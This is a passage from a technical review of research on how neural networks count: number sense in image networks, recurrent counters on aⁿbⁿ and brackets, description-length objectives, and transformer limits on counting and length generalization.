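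Later studies looked beyond single units. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), Brandes, Groot and Alhama suggested that dots might be an unfair test for a network that had learned from photographs. They trained networks on computer-generated pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, and tested them on 16,000 such pictures. Only 0.39% of units passed the test for number selectivity in the network trained to recognize objects, and 0.05% in the one trained to name their number. Yet the second network scored 0.64 at naming the number, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.06.

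A network can represent number without number-selective units by spreading the information over many units. Suppose one unit's activity is the number of objects plus their size, and another's is the number minus the size. Both depend on size, so neither would pass the test for number selectivity, but their sum is twice the number. Brandes and colleagues report that Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) could read number from an object-trained network more accurately when they left out the number-selective units. The share of tuned units, which the original dispute centred on, is therefore a poor measure of what a network represents.

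Brandes and colleagues could not read number well from their own object-trained network. They suggest that their task may have been harder, with 16 closely spaced numbers instead of six widely spaced ones. By contrast, *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* found that AlexNet encoded the number of things in real scenes across its units after training on photographs, but not before.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares untrained and trained versions of AlexNet to find what training adds. The two were almost equally good at picking the picture with more dots (84.5% untrained, 85.4% trained). They were then tested on picking the picture with the higher proportion of white dots, in cases where that picture had fewer white dots in total. For example, three white dots out of six is a higher proportion than four out of twelve. The untrained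 network was right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and the trained one 60.6%.

To explain the difference, Cho and colleagues treated the activity of a whole layer as a point in a space with many dimensions. Changing the number of dots moves the point in some directions, and changing the proportion of white dots moves it in others. In all 12 models they tested, training brought the two sets of directions closer to right angles. When they artificially increased the angle, deleting the information about one quantity did less damage to reading the other. Training without category labels and training on structured artificial images also separated the two quantities. So a network can compare quantities roughly without training. Visual experience helps keep number separate from other properties, though the improvement in accuracy was modest.

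### Learning exact numbers

All these networks estimate number. In *The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts* (2020), Testolin wrote that deep networks could not yet learn the concept of exact number and often fail outside the range of numbers they were trained on. In *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* (2021), Creatore, Sabathiel and Solstad tested whether the two designs behind the number-sense claims could at least learn to recognize exact numbers. The results depended on the last hidden layer.

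The design from 2012 developed summation units and made the errors typical of estimation. A summation unit responds almost equally to 19 and 20 objects, so small variations between pictures can hide the difference. The convolutional design classified numbers almost perfectly. Its units responded to the step from one particular number to the next. One unit might switch between three and four, and another between four and five, so the units' combined response differs clearly between neighbouring numbers, however large they are.

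So an image network can name the exact number of objects without going through them one by one. But it must learn from examples a separate mark for every step. Unlike the counting rule, the marks it has already learned don't provide the next one.

### A network that takes glimpses

Exact answers on familiar pictures may also fail to carry over to new objects. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, tried to solve this by imitating eye movements. Their pictures contained one to five copies of a letter on an invisible grid with 36 positions. The network processes each picture as follows:

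1. A fixed rule chooses 12 points to look at, with at least one glimpse for every letter.
2. One stream receives the contents of each glimpse, with the area around the chosen point magnified.
3. The other stream receives the coordinates of the point.
4. A recurrent layer combines the two and carries the result forward to the next glimpse.
5. A layer with one unit for each grid position marks where the letters are. The researchers trained this layer on the true positions.
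6. The output layer reads the number, from one to five, from this map.

The researchers trained the network on the letters B to E and tested it on F, G, H and J at new levels of brightness. On familiar letters and brightness levels, it was right 99.0% of the time, and a single-stream convolutional network of about the same size was right 99.9% of the time. Their results on the new pictures were very different:

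| Network | Correct on new letters and brightness |
|---|---|
| Two streams | 97.1% |
| Two streams, without the glimpse contents | 80.4% |
| Two streams, without the locations | 48.0% |
| Single-stream convolutional network | 63.0% |
| Recurrent network that sees the whole picture at every step | 42.9% |

The locations matter because the letters are identical. After three glimpses of an F, a network without locations cannot tell whether it has seen three letters or only two, one of them twice. People solve the same problem by pointing at each object as they count. The contents matter because a glimpse often falls between two letters and takes in both. The last row of the table shows that a recurrent layer is not enough by itself.

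In a harder version, the network also had to ignore the letter A. The two-stream network was right on 95.5% of new pictures and the single-stream network on 25.5%, but this comparison is less fair because the researchers had pretrained the part that reads the glimpses on all the letters, including those in the test. In both versions, the rule for choosing glimpses uses the letters' true positions, so the network never has to find them itself.

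Thompson and colleagues also found number-tuned units in the recurrent layer, with the same logarithmic curves as in monkeys. Such curves therefore cannot show whether a network estimates a quantity or goes through the items one by one. Performance on unfamiliar objects is more informative, and the two-stream network did much better on them. However, it learned only to apply five known numbers to new objects. It has no output for a sixth number, so it cannot give the correct answer for six letters.

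A robot built on a similar idea also learned from a sequence of views. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) had a robot arm move a camera across up to ten objects, one at a time, and trained a recurrent network on the images and the arm's joint positions. This network learned one, then two, then three, as children do, while networks trained only on the images were partly right about all the numbers from early in training. With a tenth of the training data, the robot's network reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for a network trained only on images.

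The arm helps less than that gap suggests. Both networks started from weights trained on photographs, which lowered the image-only network's accuracy. Without those weights, it reached 75.4% on the same data and 97.6% on the full set. The image-only network that received the whole sequence averaged its views, which discards how many there were, while the robot's network carried a state from one view to the next. Shuffling the joint positions so they no longer matched the images hardly changed accuracy. The advantage may therefore come partly from the state the network carries forward rather than from knowing where the arm is.

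## Recurrent networks that learn to keep a tally

The robot's network carried an internal state from one view to the next, and such a state could in principle hold a running total. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether networks learn to keep one through training, using a task with strings of two letters instead of pictures.

### A language that requires counting

The set aⁿbⁿ consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with n copies of a followed by n copies of b. A recurrent network reads a string one letter at a time and predicts the next one. While it is reading a's, the next letter could be another a or the first b. After the first b, exactly n − 1 more b's must follow before the string ends. To predict the end correctly for every n, the network must keep count of the a's. A machine with a fixed number of internal states would eventually reach the same state after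 two different numbers of a's, and would then treat the two strings alike.

Most of the letters are easy to predict, so average accuracy is misleading. An informal note, *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, describes a network that had only learned to repeat its input and was still correct about 85% of the time.

*A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) showed that a simple recurrent network can learn the language by counting up and down. An earlier technical report, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), describes networks with only two hidden units trained on strings up to n = 11. One network was right only up to n = 8, and another up to n = 16.

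The better network counted by shrinking and stretching distances rather than by adding and subtracting. The activities of its two units can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each a moved the point towards a fixed spot, multiplying its distance from that spot by about 0.71. Each b moved the point away from another spot, multiplying its distance from that one by about 1.46. Because 1.46 is close to 1/0.71, the b's roughly undid the a's, and the point crossed a dividing line at the last b. Higher counts need finer precision, since the distance falls to 0.4% of its starting value after 16 a's and would fall to about 10⁻¹⁵ of it after 100.

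In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber used long short-term memory (LSTM), a newer recurrent network with a separate memory cell. It did much better than earlier networks and also learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002) changed the training method. The network then needed only the ten shortest strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿ as training data to get strings right up to n = 1,000 and more.

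### A counter inside a memory cell

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained why LSTMs are good at this. At each step, the memory cell c changes as follows:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1, and the proposed content g is between −1 and 1. All three depend on the current letter and the network's previous output. If both gates are 1, and g is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell goes up by one with every a and down by one with every b, returning to zero exactly when the numbers of a's and b's match. The gates get close enough to 1 when the weights feeding them are large, which researchers call saturation.

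The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular alternative, updates its state h differently:

h(new) = z × h(old) + (1 − z) × g

Here z is between 0 and 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a proposal between −1 and 1, and it can never leave that range. A GRU that counted up from zero in steps of 0.01 would reach the upper limit at 100. Simple recurrent networks that squash their state into a fixed range have the same problem. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, have no upper limit and can count.

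Weiss and colleagues trained both gated designs on strings up to n = 100. The LSTM handled strings correctly up to n = 256, but the GRU began accepting strings with one b too many once n passed 38, well within the training range. GRUs can still keep a tally in some tasks. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) found that both GRUs and LSTMs trained to reproduce a quantity had an internal variable that counted up and then down.

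No network on a real computer can count forever. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proved that with finite precision, ReLU networks and GRUs are only as powerful as machines with a fixed number of states. This seems to contradict Weiss and colleagues on ReLU networks, but *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) shows that what a recurrent design can represent depends on the arithmetic one assumes. The limit matters little for an LSTM that counts by ones. In the common 32-bit number format, adding 1 works up to 16,777,216, and trained networks fail long before that for a different reason.

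### How small errors add up

Suppose that each a adds 0.99 to the cell and each b subtracts 1.00, and that the network predicts the end of the string as soon as the cell falls below 0.5. After n pairs, the cell should be at zero but is at −0.01 × n. The error is 0.2 after 20 pairs, too small to change any prediction, and 0.5 after 50. In a string with 51 a's, the cell is at 0.49 after the 50th b, so the network predicts the end one letter too soon. If the training strings stop at n = 20, this network makes no mistakes in training or on tests up to n = 50, then gets every longer string wrong. It fails suddenly because the error is the same at every step, unlike a person's occasional slips.

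The LSTM that failed after n = 256 had a similar drift in the opposite direction because its gates were not fully saturated. It began to predict one b too many. If it also switched at half a step, its error was only about 0.002 per pair.

A forget gate slightly below 1 does more damage, because it removes a fraction of the whole count at every step. With a gate of 0.999 and otherwise exact steps, the error after n pairs is roughly n²/1000. That is 0.1 for n = 10, 0.4 for n = 20 and about 9 for n = 100.

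### Tests on a thousand brackets

*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) based its claim on balanced brackets such as (()()), where a network has to track how many brackets are open. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, used the same set-up but added much longer tests. They trained networks with a single recurrent unit on sequences of 2 to 50 brackets. The table gives averages for ten networks of each design.

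| Design | Correct on 52 to 100 brackets | Position of the first error in sequences of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 |

Of these 30 networks, 29 got none of the 1,000-bracket sequences entirely right, and the other, a ReLU network, got 4% of them right. The LSTMs were almost perfect at twice the training length but got no sequence entirely right at 20 times the training length.

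The LSTMs and GRUs also failed at different points in the sequence. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, as if the count had reached zero too early. A leaking forget gate would cause this, and El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated gates in only a few networks. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. LSTMs with a lower error on held-out short sequences tended to get further before failing, but the error fell too slowly late in training for longer runs to be a practical solution.

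*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) derives the weights needed for exact counting in the simplest case. The network is a single unit that multiplies its old value by U, then adds a for an opening bracket or b for a closing one. Its value should be zero only when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The unit meets this requirement if and only if a = −b and U = 1.

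The sequence () must bring the unit back to zero, so b = −U × a. The sequences (()) and ()() must do so too, and subtracting one equation from the other gives b − a = U × (b − a). Either U is 1, or a and b are equal. But if a and b are equal, U must be −1, and then the unbalanced sequence (( would also give zero, which is wrong, so U must be 1.

These conditions are exact equalities, so coming close to meeting them is not enough for long sequences. Training on longer sequences brought the weights closer to the conditions, but the weights generally still did not meet them. The easier of two tasks was to judge whether a sequence had more opening than closing brackets. On this task, networks that were perfect on their training sequences of up to eight brackets averaged 92.7% accuracy on sequences of 50.

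### What a network can represent and what training finds

A proof that a network design can count establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The results above suggest that training usually gets close to them without reaching them.

Training sometimes produces a recurrent network that counts exactly, or very nearly so. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) trained 20 LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to 10, using a variant in which the gates can read the memory cell directly. Two were still right when testing stopped just past n = 100,000. If their errors added up steadily, they must have been below about 0.000005 per pair. The other 18 were right only up to n = 18 on average. There is also evidence that the LSTM design favours counting. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) found that LSTM-based networks could learn to count from one training example. *Language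 Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* reports that traditional recurrent networks easily learn to count beyond their training range, while transformers need positional information to do so.

So ordinary training can produce a network that counts exactly, but it doesn't do so reliably. One explanation is that the search for weights is sometimes unlucky, and another is that training optimizes the wrong objective.

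### Rewarding short descriptions

Networks are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is lower the more probability a network gives to each correct next letter. This does little to favor an exact counter. In the data that Nur Lan and colleagues used, each additional pair of letters makes a string 0.7 times as likely, so only about one string in 80 million has more than 50 pairs. Training would almost never include a string long enough to reveal the error in the counter that adds 0.99.

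Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced this objective with minimum description length (MDL). The score to minimize is

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| the number needed to encode the training data with the network's help. The second term is essentially the usual objective. The first makes complicated networks expensive. Weights are fractions, and simple fractions have short codes. A weight of 1 takes at most 7 bits, while 0.99, or 99/100, takes 31. An inexact step therefore has to earn its extra bits by predicting the training data better.

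This score does not change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a large population of networks and keeps the ones that score best. Using 500 strings with n no larger than 22, the algorithm found a network with a single hidden unit that adds one for every a and subtracts one for every b. The researchers proved that this network is correct for every n.

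None of the standard networks trained for comparison was perfect. The best had an accuracy of 99.8% on the predictable letters of longer strings, but a network that always predicted another b and never the end would score the same, because each long string has only one end.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, then separated the objective from the search. They set the weights of an exact LSTM counter by hand and trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one had trained on strings up to n = 21 and first failed at n = 73, where it began to predict the end one b too early. They then compared the lowest scores in the neighbourhood of each network:

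| Objective (lower is better) | Exact network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy with L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy with L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy alone did not distinguish the two, and another trained network with much worse accuracy scored slightly better than the exact one. Only MDL favoured the exact network. The L1 and L2 penalties, which discourage large weights and are supposed to improve generalization, put it at a further disadvantage because it needs large weights to saturate its gates.

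Lan and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the objective rather than from unlucky training. They are right that the usual objective does not favour the exact counter. They also wrote that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent that did well on strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings, but the two LSTMs from 2018 did. And they examined only small regions around particular networks, so an exact network outside those regions might do better.

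In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested the claim by starting from networks that were already perfect. Gradient descent moved the weights away from the exact solution in all three languages where they could test it, with or without penalties. For aⁿbⁿ, the test score barely changed, but the description of the weights grew from 274 bits to more than 5,000. A genetic search with MDL mostly kept the perfect networks or found shorter ones that were nearly as good.

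### Better objectives, or better examples

Even with a good objective, the search can fail to find the minimum. In the 2021 experiments, the genetic algorithm failed on nested brackets of two kinds, and its final network had a worse MDL score than one the researchers had built by hand. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a smooth description-length objective for transformers that gradient descent could use. The objective favoured a hand-built solution that generalized well, but standard training from random weights did not find such solutions.

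*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) argues that when training on many artificial languages helps a network learn new ones, it does so by giving the network mechanisms such as counters rather than a preference for simple languages. However, the study did not look inside the networks for those counters.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) still used gradient descent but changed the training examples. Their networks work on an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data include every symbol an expert program reads and writes and every move it makes, but not its internal states. They trained a standard recurrent network, a GRU and a new design of their own on 25 binary additions of numbers with up to three digits. All three then correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested.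 Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up only of ones takes about 50 million steps, and the network must get every step right.

The GRU's narrow range is enough here because the grid stores everything that grows with the input. The expert program for binary addition needs only 11 internal states. Papazov and colleagues also constructed programs that match the expert program on every short addition but stop too early on longer ones, so a network could have fit the training examples without learning the general method. Most of their larger networks learned it even without a reward for short descriptions.

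The networks had much more help on these arithmetic tasks than a network learning aⁿbⁿ, which sees only the finished strings. Someone who already knew the procedure had to write it out step by step.

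## Transformers tested on longer inputs than they were trained on

A recurrent network can add one to its state for each item it reads. A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel and combines them only through attention, so it has to recover the count from a weighted average.

### Why an average loses the total

Suppose a token spreads its attention evenly over the n tokens of a text. If each of the k matching tokens contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, attention returns

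(k × 1 + (n − k) × 0) / n = k/n

This is a proportion, so it is 0.5 for 3 a's among 6 letters and also for 30 among 60. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that writing a text twice doubles every count but leaves the output of such a layer unchanged.

In most language models, each token averages only over itself and the tokens before it. A deeper network can make use of this in a varied text, where the averages differ from place to place, but not in a row of identical items, where they are all equal.

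The usual solution is to put a special marker at the start of the text. If attention is spread evenly over the marker and n tokens, the marker gets a weight of 1/(n + 1) and the k matching tokens get a combined weight of k/(n + 1). Dividing the second weight by the first gives k, the count. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses these two quantities to build transformers that count, and *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) does the same for transformers that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a position encoding, which adds information about where each token stands, can also supply 1/n.

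The feed-forward layers, small networks that process each token separately between attention steps, must do the division because attention cannot. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer must have a width proportional to n to compute 1/x precisely enough to distinguish all counts up to n, so a layer of fixed size can't do it for every length. Comparing two counts is easier because it needs no division. A text has more a's than b's exactly when the a's receive more total attention weight.

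### How finely a computer can store 1/n

The marker's weight changes less as the text grows. The difference between 1/n and 1/(n + 1) is 1/(n(n + 1)), or about 1/n², so it falls from 0.009 at n = 10 to 0.000025 at n = 200.

Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1/256 and 1/128, the numbers it can store are 1/32,768 apart. The gap between 1/n and 1/(n + 1) is larger than this at n = 180, where it is 1/32,580, but smaller at n = 181, where it is 1/32,942. As n increases, the first two values that round to the same number are 1/190 and 1/191. The marker takes up one place in the average, so its weight is the same for a text of 189 tokens as for one of 190.

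Beyond that point, more and more lengths share each stored value, with about eight sharing each one between n = 1,024 and n = 2,048. Rounding changes 1/n by at most 0.4%, so a total of 1,000 calculated from the rounded value would be off by about 4 at most. This error grows in proportion to the number, as the error in a person's estimates does, but it is far smaller.

The figure of 180 applies to a single stored number. It is not a limit on transformers, because a network can spread a quantity over many units or use position encodings. With 32-bit numbers, the same problem starts only at about n = 12 million.

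*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for whole networks. It compares a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of position fades to zero with distance, the internal states at the end of the two sequences become arbitrarily similar as the sequences grow. The model predicts the next token from that final state alone, so at limited precision it must eventually give both sequences the same answer.

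They also measured this in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When they added a one to a row of about 50 ones, the final state changed by little more than the smallest difference the number format could record. Fifty is well short of 180, so the calculation for one stored number is a poor way to predict how a whole network behaves. The states stayed distinct at longer lengths when the digits varied and, in a copying task, when a comma followed every third digit in a row of ones.

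The theorem does not cover position encodings whose influence persists at long distances. It also does not fully explain the wrong answers. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, to count ones, its most common answer by far was 100, whereas a model that only confused neighbouring lengths should be off by a little.

### Counting among many kinds of token

A row of ones contains only one kind of token, but in the main task that Yehudai and colleagues study, the model must count how often the last token of a varied text appears in that text. Let d be the transformer's width, or how many numbers represent each token, and let m be the number of kinds of token.

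- If d is at least m, each kind can have a number to itself. The average over the text is then a histogram, and one layer is enough for any given length.
- If m is at least 2d, the kinds have to share numbers and interfere with each other. For some texts, the count read from the histogram is then wrong by at least an amount proportional to √n.
- A different method needs d to be only slightly larger than log m. The last token attends only to its own copies, so each copy receives a weight of 1/k. A feed-forward layer must then turn 1/k into k, which again requires a width proportional to n.

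In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), trained networks with a start marker were close to 100% accurate whenever their width exceeded the number of kinds of token.

Another theorem covers any number of layers. For some text with N copies of one token followed by one more token, the error is at least

N/2 − (H × K₁ × K₂)^L × R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here L is the number of layers and H is the number of attention heads, the separate averages computed in each layer. K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention and feed-forward layers can magnify differences, and R limits the size of the numbers that represent a token. The proof relies on the fact that two kinds of token must have similar representations if m is large. Replacing N copies of one with N copies of the other changes the correct answer by N, but the network can magnify the small difference in its input by only a limited amount. As m grows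 with d fixed, the guaranteed error approaches N/2. The paper's commentary incorrectly says that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as m grows, when it actually grows without limit.

Finding how often the most frequent token appears is harder still. For a single layer, Yehudai and colleagues prove that d × H × p must be at least proportional to the smaller of m and n, where p is the number of bits in each stored number. In their proof, they join two lists, each without repeats. The highest count in the combined list is 2 if the lists share an item and 1 if they don't, so the layer must pass on enough information about one list to check it against the other. The proof doesn't apply to models with more layers, because information can then spread across all the tokens.

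The paper's experiments only partly fit its theory. Its summary describes a strict drop in performance when the vocabulary exceeds the network's width, but the trained networks' error rose steadily with vocabulary size, and wider networks could handle larger vocabularies. Text length had a more abrupt effect. Networks trained on texts of 50 tokens did much worse as soon as the test texts were longer.

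### Teaching transformers to count past 50

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk trained small transformers to read a row of items and output the running count at each one. The training rows had 50 items, and the test rows had 100. A network that has never produced "51" can hardly be expected to do so at the 51st item, so the researchers tried several ways of teaching the larger number words without showing larger sets:

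- Number list: the network also learns to recite the numbers up to 100.
- Helper item: it counts b's up to 100 in training, but a's only up to 50.
- Shifted start: each row begins with a number, and the network counts on from there. It might count from 30 to 80, but never sees more than 50 items.

They also tested two tasks that need no new number words. In one, the model had to give the remainder after dividing the count by ten. In the other, it had to keep a separate count for each of ten kinds of item in a longer row, with no more than ten of each.

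The study compared networks without position encodings to networks using one of four kinds. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed wave pattern to each token's representation, and learned encodings add a separate trained vector for each position. Scalar encodings store the position in one of the numbers representing the token. Rotary encodings leave the content unchanged and adjust the attention weights according to the distance between tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on inputs longer than those used in training, for the best of five runs with four-layer networks.

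| Task | None | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper item | 100 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Shifted start | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.8 |
| Remainder after division by ten | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Ten kinds of item | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 98.2 |

The networks learned to produce the number list perfectly, but this did not help them count, much as two-year-olds can recite number words without being able to use them. In this task, networks with rotary encodings or no positional encodings were right only 2% of the time, even on rows of the training length. A network would get the same score by giving the same answer at all 50 items, as the averaging argument predicts. Rotary encodings change the weights, but an average of identical items is the same whatever the weights. In the shifted-start task,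 the number at the beginning can serve as a marker, and all the networks learned the training lengths.

No positional encoding was best at every task. To find the remainder, a network can subtract the first item's position from the current item's, which requires detailed information about position in the tokens themselves. To keep separate counts for ten kinds of item, a network should attend to items by kind and ignore their position. Chang and Bisk think rotary encodings do badly at keeping separate counts because they favour nearby tokens.

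Transformers with rotary encodings scored 98.9% on the shifted-start task, the closest any of these transformers came to extending counting to new numbers as children do. But the same design failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows, so it probably had not learned the general rule.

Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs with one layer were perfect on all these tasks, except that the simple network did slightly worse with ten kinds of item. The tests went only to about twice the training length, which may be too short to reveal slow drift in a recurrent counter. Three newer recurrent designs, S4, Mamba and RWKV, did much worse. Their state updates are simpler so that training can process many tokens in parallel, and Chang and Bisk suspect that the resulting loss of flexibility explains the worse results.

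### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict when a transformer will handle longer inputs than it was trained on. They write each task as a program in RASP-L, a small programming language without loops in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to solve a task on longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves it at every length and the training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those examples.

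In one study, transformers succeeded at a task called counting, in which a network given 2 and 5 had to write 2, 3, 4, 5. A network trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. But the task requires reciting numbers in order rather than finding how many items there are. The network only has to read the last number it wrote, add one and stop at the right place. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) cites this work when it lists counting among the tasks that extend to longer inputs, which readers could mistake for evidence that transformers can count items.

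C-RASP is a related language with a precise definition. Its programs can count how many tokens so far meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. For example, a program can check whether a string belongs to aⁿbⁿ, the language from the work on recurrent networks, as follows:

1. Let A be the number of a's so far.
2. Let B be the number of b's so far.
3. Mark the current position as an error if it holds an a and B is at least 1.
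4. Let E be the number of errors so far.
5. At the end, accept the string if A = B and E = 0.

For aabb, A and B are both 2 and E is 0, so the program accepts it. For abab, A and B are also equal, but the second a comes after a b, so E is 1 and the program rejects it. The network can compute each count using only evenly spread attention and compare the counts as proportions, so it never has to divide.

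Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. The learner finds a transformer that gives the right output for every input up to length n/2 and has almost the lowest possible complexity by a certain measure. Once n is large enough, that transformer is also right for every input up to length n. The theorem covers transformers with learned position encodings, or with none if the program does not refer to positions. The program for aⁿbⁿ does not refer to positions, so the learner will succeed on that task even without position encodings.

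This prediction applies only to accepting or rejecting a string. To name the number of a's, a C-RASP program would need a separate comparison for every possible answer (A = 1, A = 2 and so on), and the comparisons for 1 to 50 would not provide the one for 51. This fits the zeros in the first row of the table.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Of 17 simple languages, 13 had C-RASP programs, and the researchers proved that the other four had none. The transformers succeeded on all 13 and failed on the other four. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle solve every task in a comparable set, so what they can compute does not distinguish the tasks they succeed on from the ones they fail.

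One of the four was parity, deciding whether the number of a's is even. Changing one letter reverses the answer but changes an equally weighted average over n letters by only 1/n. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that attention cannot recognize repeating patterns of this kind at every length unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. The proof depends on limits to how sharply attention can focus, which Zhou and colleagues avoid by allowing infinite weights. David Chiang and Peter Cholak have also constructed a transformer that recognizes parity.

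Training seems to fail on parity for a more basic reason. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, yet after training on 65,536 examples, the networks were right on only 49.7% to 59.1% of those same examples. A theory of what transformers can compute at unlimited lengths does not explain this failure on short strings.

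C-RASP also appeared to make a wrong prediction. A C-RASP program can recognize parity if the number of a's has an upper limit, so transformers trained on this version should generalize to longer strings. In experiments they didn't, even with a limit of 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by program size. The program for limited parity has to list every even number up to the limit, while a program that checks for more than k a's needs only one comparison, and its size grows with the number of digits in k. They prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program size. For the more-than-k task, that number grows no faster than a power of k, and transformers generalized almost perfectly to longer strings. For limited parity, it could grow exponentially with the limit. This could explain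 the failure, but an upper bound doesn't prove that transformers had to fail.

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories. They trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to 256. C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome for 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory. Predicting failure every time would have been right for 10 tasks. One of C-RASP's errors was on a task where the network has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. C-RASP cannot model attention that depends on matching content, which real transformers use routinely.

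Even when C-RASP correctly predicts that transformers can learn a task, training may rarely succeed. A simple C-RASP program recognizes balanced brackets of one kind, and Altabaa and colleagues count this task as a success. But they trained 27 configurations five times each, and only one of the 135 networks succeeded up to length 256. That network had a start marker and no position encoding, the combination that makes counting by equal-weight averages simplest.

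### What writing down the steps adds

A transformer with 32 layers can carry out about 32 steps that depend on one another, whether its input has ten tokens or ten thousand. Each token it writes and then reads back adds another pass through all 32 layers, with that token as part of the input.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers can solve problems in arithmetic, linear equations and dynamic programming when they write out intermediate steps. Its proofs of what transformers can't do without those steps use circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps within TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can check whether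 at least a set number of their inputs are on.

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can imitate an ordinary computer by recording the machine's state and the contents of its memory. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer whose number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems assume that the transformer's numerical precision increases slowly with input length.

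Counting does not need this extra power, because TC⁰ already includes comparing counts and computing parity. Written steps help in a different way, because a model that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on as it goes through a list only has to find the next item and the next number, rather than recover the total from an average. This is closer to how people count. But when Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2, a small open model, count step by step, it inserted items that were not in the list, and its errors still grew sharply with length. GPT-5, a much larger model that OpenAI has since replaced, did better in tests by Altabaa and colleagues. With reasoning switched on, it solved most of their tasks up to the largest size they tried, 128.

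A transformer can also take more computation steps by repeating its layers. The networks in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* run the same layers more times for longer inputs. On tasks such as parity and addition, they handled inputs longer than those in training better than standard methods did.

### Why the theorems give no failure length

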